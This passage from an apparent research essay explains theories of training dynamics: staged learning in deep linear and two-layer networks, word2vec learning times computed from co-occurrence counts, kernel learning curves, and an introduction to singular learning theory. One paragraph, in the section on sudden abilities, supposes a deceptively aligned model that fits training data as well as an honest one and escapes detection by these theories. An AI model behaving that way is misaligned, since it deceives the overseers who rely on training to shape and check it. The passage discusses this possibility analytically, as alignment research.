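$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=2a(s-a),\qquad a(t)=\frac{s}{1+(s/a_0-1)\,e^{-2st/\tau}}$$

The solution is an S-shaped curve. Growth is slow at first because $a$ is small, fastest at $a=s/2$, and slow again as $a$ approaches $s$. Setting $a=s/2$ gives the half-learning time:

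$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{a_0}-1\right)$$

With $a_0=0.001$, a mode of strength 4 is half learned at about $1.04\tau$ and a mode of strength 1 at about $3.45\tau$. At a learning rate of 0.001, these times are roughly steps 1,040 and 3,450.

The hidden layer produces this staging. Without one, the equation for a mode is $\tau\,da/dt=s-a$, so every mode starting near zero is half learned at about $0.69\tau$, regardless of its strength.

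### Plateaus and drops from smooth equations

Putting the two modes into one network gives the following course of training. The loss column leaves out the constant.

| Time | Mode with $s=4$ | Mode with $s=1$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0$ | 0.001 | 0.001 | 8.50 |
| $0.5\tau$ | 0.054 | 0.003 | 8.28 |
| $1.0\tau$ | 1.71 | 0.007 | 3.12 |
| $1.5\tau$ | 3.90 | 0.020 | 0.49 |
| $2.5\tau$ | 4.00 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
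| $3.5\tau$ | 4.00 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| $5.0\tau$ | 4.00 | 0.96 | 0.001 |

The loss barely moves at first, falls by about 95% within one $\tau$, stays near 0.5 for a while and then falls again. These steps come from equations in which nothing changes abruptly. While $a$ is much smaller than $s$, it grows exponentially, and the mode of strength 1 doubles about every $0.35\tau$. It takes about nine doublings to get from 0.001 to 0.5, and the first six leave it below 0.1, where it has hardly any effect on the loss. Smaller initial weights add doublings to the wait but don't slow the rise, so the steps look sharper.

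The plateaus have a geometric meaning too. With both modes at zero the gradient vanishes, although the loss is far from its minimum, and the same happens when the strong mode is complete and the weak one is at zero. Such stationary points, from which some directions lead downhill, are saddle points. Training starts near one saddle, lingers, escapes to the neighbourhood of the next and ends at the minimum. Theorists call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics. (These transitions happen over training time, unlike the Bayesian phase transitions of SLT, which happen as the amount of data grows.)

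Real networks do not start out aligned with the modes of their data, so Saxe and colleagues also simulated a linear network and one with a tanh hidden layer, both starting from small random weights. The strength of each mode followed the order and shape the formula predicts, but with some delay in reaching half strength, which they plot but do not quantify in the text. The delay arises because random weights must first align with the modes and because the tanh compresses large signals. Later work explains that alignment adds little delay because weights near zero turn towards the useful directions much faster than they grow. The alignment assumption is therefore nearly true by the time a mode matters to the loss.

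### What survives in nonlinear networks

Experiments on ordinary networks show a looser version of the same behaviour. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which networks learned simple functions before more complex ones. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) lists reports of stepwise loss curves in convolutional networks and vision transformers, depending on the scale of the initial weights or on how strongly the features change. "Simple" has an exact meaning only in the solvable cases. The deep linear network first learns the modes with the strongest correlations in the data, which a person might not call simple.

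*Make Haste Slowly* (2025) gets exact results for nonlinear networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, by building the networks out of linear parts. Kunin and colleagues instead approximate gradient flow with a simpler algorithm, alternating gradient flows (AGF), which applies to two-layer networks with small initial weights. These networks train in the rich regime, where internal features change to suit the data. With large initial weights, they would train in the lazy regime.

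AGF treats each neuron as either dormant, with weights near zero, or active. Dormant neurons contribute almost nothing to the output, so they do not affect one another. Each responds only to the residual $r(x)$, which is what the active neurons have so far failed to explain. The utility of a neuron with weights $\theta$ and output $f_i$ is its correlation with that residual:

$$\mathcal{U}_i(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\langle f_i(x;\theta),\,r(x)\rangle\big]$$

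A dormant neuron first turns towards the direction of highest utility and then grows at a rate that depends on the utility it has reached. The first neuron to reach a norm of 1 becomes active. AGF then adjusts all the active neurons together until the loss stops falling, computes the new residual and repeats the process with the remaining dormant neurons.

For a neuron whose output is a product of two weights, and which is already aligned, the time of this jump is

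$$t_{\text{jump}}=\frac{\tau}{2\,\mathcal{U}}\ln\frac{1}{\|\theta(0)\|}$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is the utility of the neuron's direction at norm 1. We can check this against the two-mode network above. There the utility is $s/2$ and the initial norm is $\sqrt{0.002}\approx0.045$, so the jumps come at $0.78\tau$ and $3.11\tau$, compared with exact half-learning times of $1.04\tau$ and $3.45\tau$. The order is right and the times are rough. They improve as the initial weights shrink, because the rise itself then takes up less of the total.

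Kunin and colleagues' hardest test of AGF is modular addition, or addition on a clock face. With 20 positions, 15 plus 8 is 3. They represented each number by shifting a fixed pattern of 20 values around the circle, and built the pattern from three waves with Fourier coefficients of 10, 5 and 2.5. The neurons squared their inputs. For this network, they proved that neurons tuned to the strongest wave have the highest utility, that this utility grows as the cube of the coefficient, and that six neurons are enough to learn one wave completely. Once the network has learned a wave, the residual has the same form with that wave removed, so neurons tuned to the next strongest wave then have the highest utility.

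The theory therefore predicts the order 10, 5, 2.5 and a loss that steps down from 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31 and finally to zero. Because utility scales with the cube of the coefficient, the wave with coefficient 5 has an eighth of the utility of the wave with coefficient 10. In simulation, a network of 18 neurons learned the waves in the predicted order, and its curves closely followed those from AGF. This is strong evidence about what the network learns and in what order, but weaker evidence about timing. The closed formula for the jump times gives only a lower bound, because it assumes that neurons align instantly, and the close match came from running AGF numerically from the same initial weights. The network was trained on all 400 pairs of numbers, so the experiment does not test grokking, the delayed generalisation that can occur when networks are trained on only some of the pairs.

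Kunin and colleagues have proved that AGF converges to true gradient flow, but their proof covers only diagonal linear networks, in which each input feature has its own pair of weights. AGF is also restricted to two-layer networks. Real loss curves often show no visible steps, and Kunin and colleagues suggest that a smooth curve might be the sum of many small transitions. That could be true, but it makes the theory harder to refute on large models, since both smooth and stepped curves would then count as evidence for it.

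### How depth changes the wait

Rawal and DeWeese get a result for deeper networks by analyzing only how long the first plateau lasts, rather than the full sequence of stages. In their setup, the first $r$ layers start at a small scale $\varepsilon$ and the remaining layers start at ordinary size.

Linear networks are tractable partly because the difference in squared size between neighbouring layers stays constant during training. A smooth nonlinearity $\sigma$ breaks this rule by an amount that depends on $z\sigma'(z)-\sigma(z)$. For tanh this is about −0.0007 at $z=0.1$ and −0.34 at $z=1$. Near the starting point, where all signals are small, the rule is therefore almost exact, and Rawal and DeWeese prove that it stays accurate enough until the network escapes. The escape time is of the order of

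$$\frac1\Gamma\ \ (r=1),\qquad \frac{1}{\Gamma}\ln\frac1\varepsilon\ \ (r=2),\qquad \frac{1}{\Gamma}\,\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}\ \ (r\ge3)$$

where $\Gamma=\|\mathbb{E}[yx]\|$ is the strength of the linear correlation between the target and the inputs. Total depth, width and the choice of activation affect only the constant in front.

Shrinking $\varepsilon$ lengthens the plateau much more when more layers are small. In the corresponding linear calculation, with an escape threshold of 0.1 and the constants set to 1, shrinking $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.001 lengthens the plateau from 2.3 to 4.6 with two small layers, from 90 to 990 with three, and from 4,950 to 499,950 with four.

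To test the law, Rawal and DeWeese fitted one constant for each $r$ from 1 to 6 at the smallest initial scale, then used these constants to predict the escape times at the larger scales. The predictions agreed closely with simulations from 12 independent initialisations. These were real forecasts because the fit did not use the larger scales, but the data were artificial and came from a known teacher network. The law also does not cover some simple targets, such as the product of two independent inputs with mean zero, which has no linear correlation with either input and therefore makes $\Gamma$ zero.

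Their other result shows that the network can learn several features in a single drop in the loss. When the network has a single output, all the features in the target that correlate linearly with the inputs contribute to one growing signal, in proportions that the target and the inputs fix in advance. The network therefore learns these features together as it leaves the first saddle.

### Learning times computed from word counts

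*Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) uses real text. Artificial data would have made the theory easier to solve but also easier to dismiss. Word2vec is a 2013 algorithm that learns a vector for each word from the words that occur near it. Arithmetic on these vectors can complete analogies. For example, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

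Karkada and colleagues replaced the word2vec loss with its leading terms for small vectors and chose convenient weights for the word pairs. Training then amounts to approximating a fixed matrix, which for one such choice is

$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is how often words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, and $P_iP_j$ is how often they would if words were independent. A pair that occurs together three times as often as chance has an entry of 1 in $M$, a pair that occurs together exactly as often as chance has 0, and a pair that never occurs together has −2. The model's modes are the eigenvectors of $M$. A mode with eigenvalue $\lambda$ and initial size $a_0$ is about half learned at time $(1/\lambda)\ln(\lambda/a_0)$, which is the deep linear result in different units.

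The order and timing of learning can therefore be calculated from word counts before training. Karkada and colleagues tested this on 2 billion tokens (words or word pieces) of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and vectors of 200 numbers. The measured growth of the modes in their simplified model matched the formula well, even though the experiment used random batches and initial weights that were not especially small. The leading modes were easy to interpret, with one corresponding to names of people, another to government and a third to geography. By the hundredth mode, the nearest words had no obvious theme.

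These results would be of little use for understanding word2vec if the simplified model did not resemble it. On a standard analogy test, word2vec scored 68.0% and the simplified model 65.1%. Factorising $M$ directly, without any training, gave 66.3% and took about ten minutes on one consumer graphics card. Factorising an older matrix that theorists had linked to word2vec gave 8.4%, or 50.6% with its negative entries set to zero. The older matrix describes the solution that a model of unlimited size would reach, but a model with only 200 numbers per word reaches a quite different solution.

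This seems the most convincing of the recent results, because it predicts features of natural language that people can recognise, using statistics available before training. It still rests on approximations: the argument for random initial weights is a derivation and not yet a rigorous proof, and the model uses one set of vectors where word2vec has two. Word2vec is also far smaller than a modern language model. The result depends on the convenient weights too, because with general weights the matrix problem is NP-hard and nobody can describe the training. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that, in a simplified model of next-word prediction, reweighting the squared loss made the model learn all the modes at the same time. The order of learning therefore depends on both the data and the loss, so a developer who changes the loss may change the order.

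### What this implies about sudden abilities

In all these models, an ability that appears suddenly in the loss has already been growing for some time, and someone who knew which direction to measure could predict it. In the two-mode network, the weak mode has a strength of 0.0027 at $0.5\tau$ and 0.0073 at $1.0\tau$, while the strong mode still dominates the loss. That growth rate implies $s=1$, and the formula then predicts that the weak mode will be half-learned at $3.45\tau$.

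The same formula shows why it is risky to stop a run early and assume that the data contain nothing else to learn. With $a_0=0.001$, a mode of strength 0.1 is half learned at about $23\tau$. A model tested at $10\tau$ would show almost no sign of the mode, even though it would learn it with more training.

A single ability may depend on several modes, however. Word2vec is not trained to complete analogies, and Karkada and colleagues found that each kind of analogy depends mainly on a handful of modes, while many others add noise. As the model learned more modes, the signal for an analogy first grew clearer and then noisier. The score did not always fall as the noise grew, because the word vectors also moved apart, which left fewer wrong answers nearby. Although the theory gives every mode in closed form, the clarity of the signal predicted the score only coarsely.

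Forecasting also requires a list of the modes before training. In the deep linear network, the modes come from the correlations between inputs and outputs; in modular addition, from a Fourier transform; and in the word2vec model, from co-occurrence counts. Nobody has an equivalent list for a large language model. Researchers might find a relevant direction by studying a finished model, but that is too late to forecast the run that produced it.

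These theories are also hard to apply to deceptive alignment, because their modes are input directions, topics or frequencies, and none corresponds to a goal or a deceptive policy. The theories order modes by how much each reduces the training loss, so they cannot distinguish an honest model from a deceptive one that fits the training data equally well.

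## Predicting generalisation in very wide networks

The calculations of learning order mostly treat the correlations in the data as known exactly. A real training set is a finite sample, so a theory of generalisation also has to account for the errors a network makes because it has seen too few examples. Theorists can calculate these errors mainly for very wide networks. If such a network is also in the lazy regime, formulas predict its average test error after $n$ examples, and they work surprisingly well on images.

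### Why width makes a network simpler

Consider a network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons, each with input weights $w_i$, an output weight $a_i$ and a nonlinearity $\sigma$:

$$f(x;\theta)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^m a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x)$$

The initial weights are random, so the $m$ terms in the sum differ in sign and partly cancel, giving the sum a typical size of $\sqrt m$. The factor of $1/\sqrt m$ in front keeps the output about the same size at any width. As $m$ grows, averages over the neurons approach fixed values, just as the pressure of a gas doesn't depend on where each molecule is.

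Now suppose training has to change the output by 1. If every neuron's contribution shifts by $\delta$ in the helpful direction, the output changes by $\sqrt m\,\delta$, so $\delta$ only needs to be about $1/\sqrt m$, which is 0.1 for 100 neurons and 0.01 for 10,000. In this regime, called the lazy regime, the neurons of a very wide network hardly change, even though the output changes by 1. If we change the scaling factor from $1/\sqrt m$ to $1/m$, the output changes only by $\delta$. Each neuron then has to change by about 1 whatever the width, and this is called the rich regime.

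Width therefore does not determine which regime a network trains in. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that almost any smooth model can train lazily if its initial output is zero and we multiply its output by a large number $\alpha$. Over a fixed (suitably rescaled) training time, the weights move by order $1/\alpha$, and the model's output stays within order $1/\alpha$ of that of a version linear in its weights.

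A model with one weight, $\alpha(w^2-1)$, illustrates that a linear approximation is accurate when training barely moves the weights. The weight starts at $w=1$, where the output is zero, and the model is trained to output 1. With $\alpha=30$, the weight moves only to 1.017, and a linear approximation made at the start gives the same value to three decimal places. With $\alpha=0.1$, the weight has to move to 3.32, but the approximation gives 6.

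Simon and colleagues demonstrate the same thing with a "student" network of 200 neurons that learns to imitate a "teacher" network of three neurons on two-dimensional inputs. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the student's weights grow a great deal and cluster around the teacher's three directions. With a multiplier of 30 and the same width, the weights barely move, although the loss still falls.

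The original experiment by Chizat and colleagues varied the size of the initial weights instead. This has a similar effect for this kind of network, because doubling every weight multiplies the output by four. They also measured how much lazy training worsens test error with 100-dimensional inputs. The error grew with the size of the initial weights, then levelled off at exactly the linearised model's error.

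### From gradients to kernel regression

If the weights stay close to their initial values $\theta_0$, we can replace the network by its first-order expansion:

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

Gradient flow on the squared loss $\tfrac12\sum_i(f(x_i)-y_i)^2$ moves the weights at the rate $-\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)\nabla f(x_i;\theta_0)$. Substituting this into the expansion tells us how the output changes at any input $x$, including inputs outside the training set:

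$$\frac{df(x)}{dt}=-\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big),\qquad K(x,x')=\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla f(x';\theta_0)$$

$K$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Every network has one at each moment of training, but it normally changes as the weights move, which makes the equation hard to solve. In the infinite-width limit with the $1/\sqrt m$ scaling, it no longer depends on which random weights we drew, and it stays fixed throughout training. The equation is then linear. If the network starts with an output of zero everywhere, training ends at

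$$f(x)=\mathbf k(x)^\top \mathbf K^{-1}\mathbf y$$

where $\mathbf K$ holds the kernel between every pair of training inputs, $\mathbf k(x)$ holds the kernel between $x$ and each training input, and $\mathbf y$ holds the training targets. Statisticians knew this formula as kernel regression long before anyone applied it to neural networks.

We can use this result to predict which function training selects in a lazy network. The functions $3x$ and $1.5x^2$ both fit the example $x=2$, $y=6$, but they give 30 and 150 at $x=10$. The model $f(x)=\theta_1x+\theta_2x^2$ can represent both. Its kernel is $xx'+x^2x'^2$, so the trained model learns $0.6x+1.2x^2$ and gives $\frac{420}{20}\times 6=126$ at $x=10$. If we write the second term as $0.1\,\theta_2x^2$ instead, the model can represent the same functions, but its prediction at $x=10$ becomes 34.6. The whole inductive bias is in the kernel, which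 we can calculate before training.

### What a network learns from n examples

*Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, 2020) derived the expected test error, averaged over training sets, using methods from statistical physics and building on earlier work by Sollich. The aim was to predict typical performance rather than bound the worst case. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) rederived the result in a simpler form.

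First split the kernel into modes, $K(x,x')=\sum_i\lambda_i\phi_i(x)\phi_i(x')$. The functions $\phi_i$ are uncorrelated over the data distribution and each has an average square of 1. The eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the kernel favours that function. Then write the target as $\sum_i v_i\phi_i(x)$. The learnability of a mode is the fraction of it that the network learns on average:

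$$\mathcal L_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa},\qquad \sum_i\mathcal L_i=n$$

The second equation fixes $\kappa$. It amounts to a budget in which each training example buys one unit of learnability, and the modes compete for the units. With noise of variance $\varepsilon^2$ in the labels, the expected squared error is

$$\mathcal E=\mathcal E_0\Big(\sum_i(1-\mathcal L_i)^2v_i^2+\varepsilon^2\Big),\qquad \mathcal E_0=\frac{n}{n-\sum_i\mathcal L_i^2}$$

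Suppose a kernel has one mode with an eigenvalue of 1 and ten with an eigenvalue of 0.1, and we train on five examples. Solving $\frac{1}{1+\kappa}+\frac{1}{0.1+\kappa}=5$ gives $\kappa\approx0.142$. The strong mode has a learnability of about 0.88 and each weak mode about 0.41, and the learnabilities of all eleven modes add up to 5, the number of examples. The table repeats the calculation for other values of $n$. The two error columns are for a noiseless target made of a single mode with $v=1$, so predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 1.

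| $n$ | $\kappa$ | Strong mode learned | Each weak mode learned | Error, strong target | Error, weak target | $\mathcal E_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.547 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 1.09 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.142 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 11.1 |

With one example, the error on a weak target is 1.09, which is worse than with no data, because the network attributes the weak mode's signal to the strong mode. With ten examples, the network multiplies label noise by 11 because it has nearly as many examples as modes and fits the noise almost exactly. If the label noise has variance 0.1, the total error on the weak target rises from 0.88 at five examples to 1.22 at ten. This is a small case of double descent, in which test error gets worse and then better again as a model or dataset grows.

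The budget is a theorem: the total is exactly $n$ for kernel regression without a ridge (a penalty on large functions) and less than $n$ with one. The derivation of the error formula is not rigorous. It replaces the kernel's features with independent Gaussian ones that have the same statistics, and it makes further approximations that need a large $n$, so the table only illustrates how the formula works.

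For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions, Bordelon and colleagues show that a lazy network learns functions in stages as the dataset grows. It needs roughly $d^k/k!$ examples to learn polynomials of degree $k$. In 30 dimensions, that is about 30 examples for linear functions, 450 for quadratic ones and 4,500 for cubic ones.

Lazy networks cannot learn some functions without seeing a large fraction of all possible inputs. One example is parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Simon, Dickens and colleagues combine the budget with a known ordering of the eigenvalues to show that, for an odd number of bits $d$, a lazy fully connected network needs at least $2^{d-1}(1-\sqrt{\mathcal E})$ examples to reach an error of $\mathcal E$. For 21 bits and an error of 0.25, that is 524,288 examples, or a quarter of all possible strings. A similar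 bound for a dangerous ability would be useful to alignment researchers, but only if it applied to the networks people actually train.

### Tests on images

Bordelon and colleagues tested the theory on 8,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, using both kernel regression and a trained network, and reported perfect agreement in total error. The theory also matched results from finite networks on artificial data, averaged over 25 trials, including one network with 10,000 hidden neurons and one with 500 in each hidden layer. They calculated the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients for the MNIST test from all 8,000 images, including the test images, so it was not quite a forecast.

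Simon, Dickens and colleagues kept the two apart. They estimated the modes from about 10,000 training images and measured errors on separate test images, for two-class problems from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Networks with four hidden layers of 500 neurons agreed well with the predictions over 15 trials. On an artificial problem with eight binary inputs, the predictions remained informative at a width of only 50. (Whether finite networks stay close enough to infinite ones in general is a separate question.)

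Extracting the modes from 10,000 images takes about as long as running kernel regression once, so a sceptic could say that the prediction saves very little. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, remove this step. They start from the covariance matrix of the inputs, which records how strongly the images vary in each direction. If the variances along its principal directions are $\gamma_1,\gamma_2,\dots$, they propose that the kernel's modes are approximately products of Hermite polynomials (a standard family of polynomials suited to Gaussian data), with eigenvalues

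$$\lambda_\alpha\approx c_{|\alpha|}\prod_i\gamma_i^{\alpha_i}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the degree of the polynomial in direction $i$, $|\alpha|$ is the total degree, and the numbers $c_0,c_1,c_2,\dots$ come from the kernel. Suppose two directions have variances 1 and 0.1, and each extra degree divides $c$ by 4. Up to a common factor, the eigenvalue is 0.25 for a linear function of the first direction, 0.0625 for a quadratic function of the first, and 0.025 for a linear function of the second. So the network needs less data to learn a quadratic function of the first direction, in which the images vary a lot, than a linear function of the second, in which they vary little.

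Karkada and colleagues prove the approximation for Gaussian data in two limiting cases. Images are not Gaussian, but the predicted learning curves closely follow the measured ones on CIFAR-5m (a much larger relative of CIFAR-10), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet. For polynomial targets on ImageNet, Karkada and colleagues also predict both the constant factor and the growth rate of the number of examples kernel regression needs to reduce the error to 0.5. They still need labels to calculate the target's coefficients.

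The approximation gets worse as the data get simpler, from CIFAR to SVHN to MNIST to tabular data, because simpler data look less Gaussian. It also fails when the kernel is too narrow for the spread of the data and, for some kernels including the ReLU NTK, when the data vary in too few directions.

The kernel theory can also be compared, more loosely, with ordinary networks. In 2020 Nakkiran and colleagues observed that early in training a network's test error hardly depends on the size of its training set. In the kernel theory, stopping early acts like a ridge. It keeps $\kappa$ from falling below a level set by the training time, and extra examples can't lower $\kappa$ until training has gone on long enough. Simon, Dickens and colleagues plotted kernel regression on MNIST beside a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and the curves have the same shape. Since the data and the models both differ,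 this supports the explanation but does not test its numerical predictions.

### What lazy networks miss

These tests all involve kernel regression or networks close to it. The main objection to the theory is that useful networks learn features and lazy ones don't, so the theory will mispredict how much data useful networks need. By the count above, a lazy network in 30 dimensions needs about 4,500 examples to learn a cubic function, even if the function depends on only one direction. A network that first learned that direction would have a much easier problem. Simon and colleagues cite proofs that, for Gaussian inputs and targets of this kind, nonlinear networks do need fewer examples than kernel methods.

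In the table, the error on one weak mode was 0.68 with five examples. If training raised that mode's eigenvalue from 0.1 to 1 and left the others unchanged, the same formula would give an error of about 0.05. This cannot happen in the lazy theory, where the kernel is assumed to stay fixed.

The evidence from practical networks points the same way. Chizat and colleagues found that convolutional networks for image recognition got worse as they were made lazier, until they did no better than some classical linear methods. They conclude that laziness is unlikely to explain the success of deep learning on difficult tasks, and this seems right. (Fine-tuning a language model may be an exception, since it can be nearly linear in the weights.)

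The formulas may still hold if we use the kernel of the trained network. Simon, Dickens and colleagues cite evidence from Wei and colleagues that the Gaussian assumption remains accurate for such kernels. Using the trained kernel can help explain a network we already have, but we only know that kernel after training. A developer who wants to reject a training recipe in advance would also need a theory of how the kernel changes during training.

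### Theories of the rich regime

Mean-field theory starts from the $1/m$ scaling. Instead of following each neuron, it follows the density $\rho(\theta)$ of neurons with weights $\theta$. The network's output is the average of the neurons' outputs $\varphi(x;\theta)$ over this density, and under gradient flow on the squared loss the density obeys

$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t}=-\nabla\cdot(\rho\,v),\qquad v(\theta)=\mathbb E_x\big[r(x)\,\nabla_\theta\varphi(x;\theta)\big]$$

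where $r(x)$ is the part of the target that the network has not yet fitted. Each neuron moves in whatever direction best reduces the remaining error. The difficulty is that $r$ depends on $\rho$, so the equation is nonlinear and has no general closed solution. In special cases, such as a target that depends on a few directions of Gaussian inputs, theorists can reduce it to a handful of equations and solve those.

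According to Chizat and colleagues, earlier work proved a general theorem that a two-layer network in this limit reaches the lowest possible loss if its initial weights are diverse enough. The theorem applies to infinitely many neurons, and we can't use it to predict which features a given finite network will have learned after a given number of steps.

For deeper networks, the corresponding tool is dynamical mean-field theory. Pehlevan's *Deep Learning Theory Beyond the Kernel Limit* describes a theory of this type that gives insight into the internal representations networks develop under different learning rules. The method replaces all the neurons in a layer with one typical neuron that has a random history. The layer's averages drive this neuron, and its statistics must reproduce those averages. The unknowns are correlations, which measure how similar the layer's response to one example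 at one time is to its response to another example at another time. Solving for them shows how the features, and so the kernel, change during training.

The full calculation is practical only for small problems because it has so many unknowns. With $P$ examples and $T$ time steps, each layer has about $(PT)^2$ unknown correlations, which is 100 million for 100 examples and 100 steps, and 2.5 million billion for 50,000 examples and 1,000 steps. The result is also closer to a simulation of an infinitely wide network than to a formula. The rich regime has no equivalent yet of the learnability formula, which predicts the test error for any target from a list of eigenvalues and coefficients. Simon and colleagues say that each solvable nonlinear model describes part of the behaviour and that no unified framework has emerged. The scaling behind these limits has been more immediately useful, because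 it is the basis of the μP rule for carrying settings from small models to large ones.

Some predictions of kernel theory still hold when networks learn features. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer networks in the rich regime, each on a single polynomial of Gaussian or CIFAR-5m data, and recorded how long each took to reach an error of 0.1. The kernel eigenvalue $\lambda$ of each polynomial predicted well the order in which the networks reached that error. The time grew as $\lambda^{-1/2}$, so a polynomial with a hundredth of the eigenvalue took about ten times as long. In a lazy network it would take about a hundred times as long, because the error in each mode decays at a rate proportional to $\lambda$. For these simple targets, then, the kernel theory predicts the order but not the times. This is a much weaker result than a prediction of test error, and it does not show that one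 network learning many polynomials at once would learn them in the same order.

### Errors on a different distribution

Bordelon and colleagues define test error as the average error over new inputs from the same distribution as the training data. The modes also depend on that distribution, because they are defined to be uncorrelated and have an average square of 1 over inputs drawn from it. As with the classical bounds, a low predicted error is therefore no evidence about error on inputs from a different distribution.

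The kernel theory covers such inputs, because it gives the lazy network's output at any input once we know the training set, as it did at $x=10$. Simon, Dickens and colleagues also derive the mean and variance of each coefficient that the network learns, so we can calculate the average error on a shifted distribution if we know how the modes behave there. In the case with five training examples and a strong target, the error was 0.03, and the learned coefficient of each weak mode had a variance of about 0.001. Suppose one weak mode has an average square of 100 instead of 1 in deployment, and the modes stay uncorrelated. That mode now adds 0.10 to the error, and the total rises to about 0.13, even though the network is the same.

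Simon, Dickens and colleagues suggest using these tools to build toy safety problems, where the training data fit both the intended function and a simpler, unwanted one, and the formulas predict which of them kernel regression will favour. That would be worth doing, but when the data are ambiguous, a lazy network learns a fixed blend of the functions that fit, as the model that learned $0.6x+1.2x^2$ did. Alignment researchers usually worry instead about a network that learns only one of them.

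Using the formulas to predict generalisation in deployment requires two assumptions that cannot be obtained from the training data. One is about how large each mode becomes on the new inputs and how the modes are correlated there. The other is that the correct answers still follow the same target function.

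## Predicting stages of training with singular learning theory

The kernel formulas predict test error for networks whose features barely change, and theories of the rich regime rarely produce a formula. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory (SLT) covers networks that learn features, but it models Bayesian learning instead of gradient descent. It describes which region of weights the posterior favours after $n$ examples. This region can change suddenly as $n$ grows, and some alignment researchers suspect that the stages of real training have a similar cause.

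### Why the classical formula fails

Bayesian statisticians measure how strongly the posterior favours a region $U$ of weights by the region's free energy:

$$F_n(U)=-\log\int_U e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw$$

Here $w$ denotes the weights, $\varphi$ the prior and $L_n$ the average loss on the $n$ examples. Logarithms are natural. A region with lower free energy has more posterior probability, by a factor of about 2.7 for each unit of difference.

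For a model with $d$ weights, the textbook approximation to this integral is

$$F_n\approx nL_n(w^*)+\frac d2\log n+\frac12\log\det H$$

where $w^*$ is the best setting of the weights and $H$ is the curvature of the loss there. The derivation assumes a regular model, in which different weights always give different functions and the loss curves upwards in every direction at its minimum.

Neural networks are not regular. For example, the neuron $f(x)=a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(bx)$ computes the same function with $b=1$, $a=3$ as with $b=2$, $a=1.5$, so the best weights form a curve. The loss is flat along this curve, so $\det H$ is zero, and a model like this is called singular. The logarithm of $\det H$ is then minus infinity, and the term $\frac d2\log n$ is also wrong because it counts two weights when the data determine only their product.

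Daniel Murfet is one of the main researchers applying SLT to deep learning. In the podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (AXRP, 2024), he explains that he thinks SLT matters because regions of weights differ in how freely the weights can change without changing the network's function, depending on how those regions model the data. He agrees that a symmetry like this rescaling would be rather boring on its own.

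### Measuring complexity by volume

SLT replaces $d/2$ with a number that can differ from one solution to another. To define it, take a minimum $w^*$ of the loss and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks,

$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\Big(\log\frac1\epsilon\Big)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), and the whole number $m$ is usually 1.

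With a single weight and the loss $w^2$, the weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum lie between $-\sqrt\epsilon$ and $\sqrt\epsilon$. Their volume is $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, and the LLC is the exponent, 1/2. With the loss $w^4$, the volume is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and the LLC is 1/4. If we reduce the tolerance $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.0001, the first volume falls from 0.2 to 0.02 and the second only from 0.63 to 0.2. The flatter minimum is simpler in the sense that the weight needs less precision to reach a low loss. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) describes the LLC as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when we halve an already small tolerance.

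A regular model with $d$ weights has an LLC of $d/2$. The neuron above has two weights but an LLC of 1/2, because only one direction changes the function. Unlike measures based on curvature, the LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates for the weights, so rescaling a network's layers can't make it look simpler.

Watanabe's free energy formula follows from this volume by a rough argument. The factor $e^{-nL_n}$ suppresses weights whose loss is more than about $1/n$ above the minimum, so the integral is roughly $e^{-nL_n(w^*)}$ times $V(1/n)$. Taking minus the logarithm gives

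$$F_n\approx nL_n(w^*)+\lambda\log n$$

plus smaller terms. The rigorous proof needs algebraic geometry and some technical conditions, which hold automatically if the model can represent the true source of the data exactly. Lau and colleagues say that it's unclear how reasonable these conditions are for real data.

### When the simpler solution wins

Suppose the model has two solutions. One is simple, with coefficient $\lambda_1$, and the other is more complex, with coefficient $\lambda_2=\lambda_1+5$, but has a loss lower by 0.01. The difference in free energy is

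$$F_{\text{simple}}-F_{\text{complex}}\approx 0.01\,n-5\log n$$

The first term grows faster, so the complex solution eventually wins. The switch comes when $n/\log n=5/0.01=500$, which gives $n\approx4{,}170$.

| Examples | Cost of higher loss | Saving in complexity | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20.0 | 38.0 | 66 million to 1 for the simple solution |
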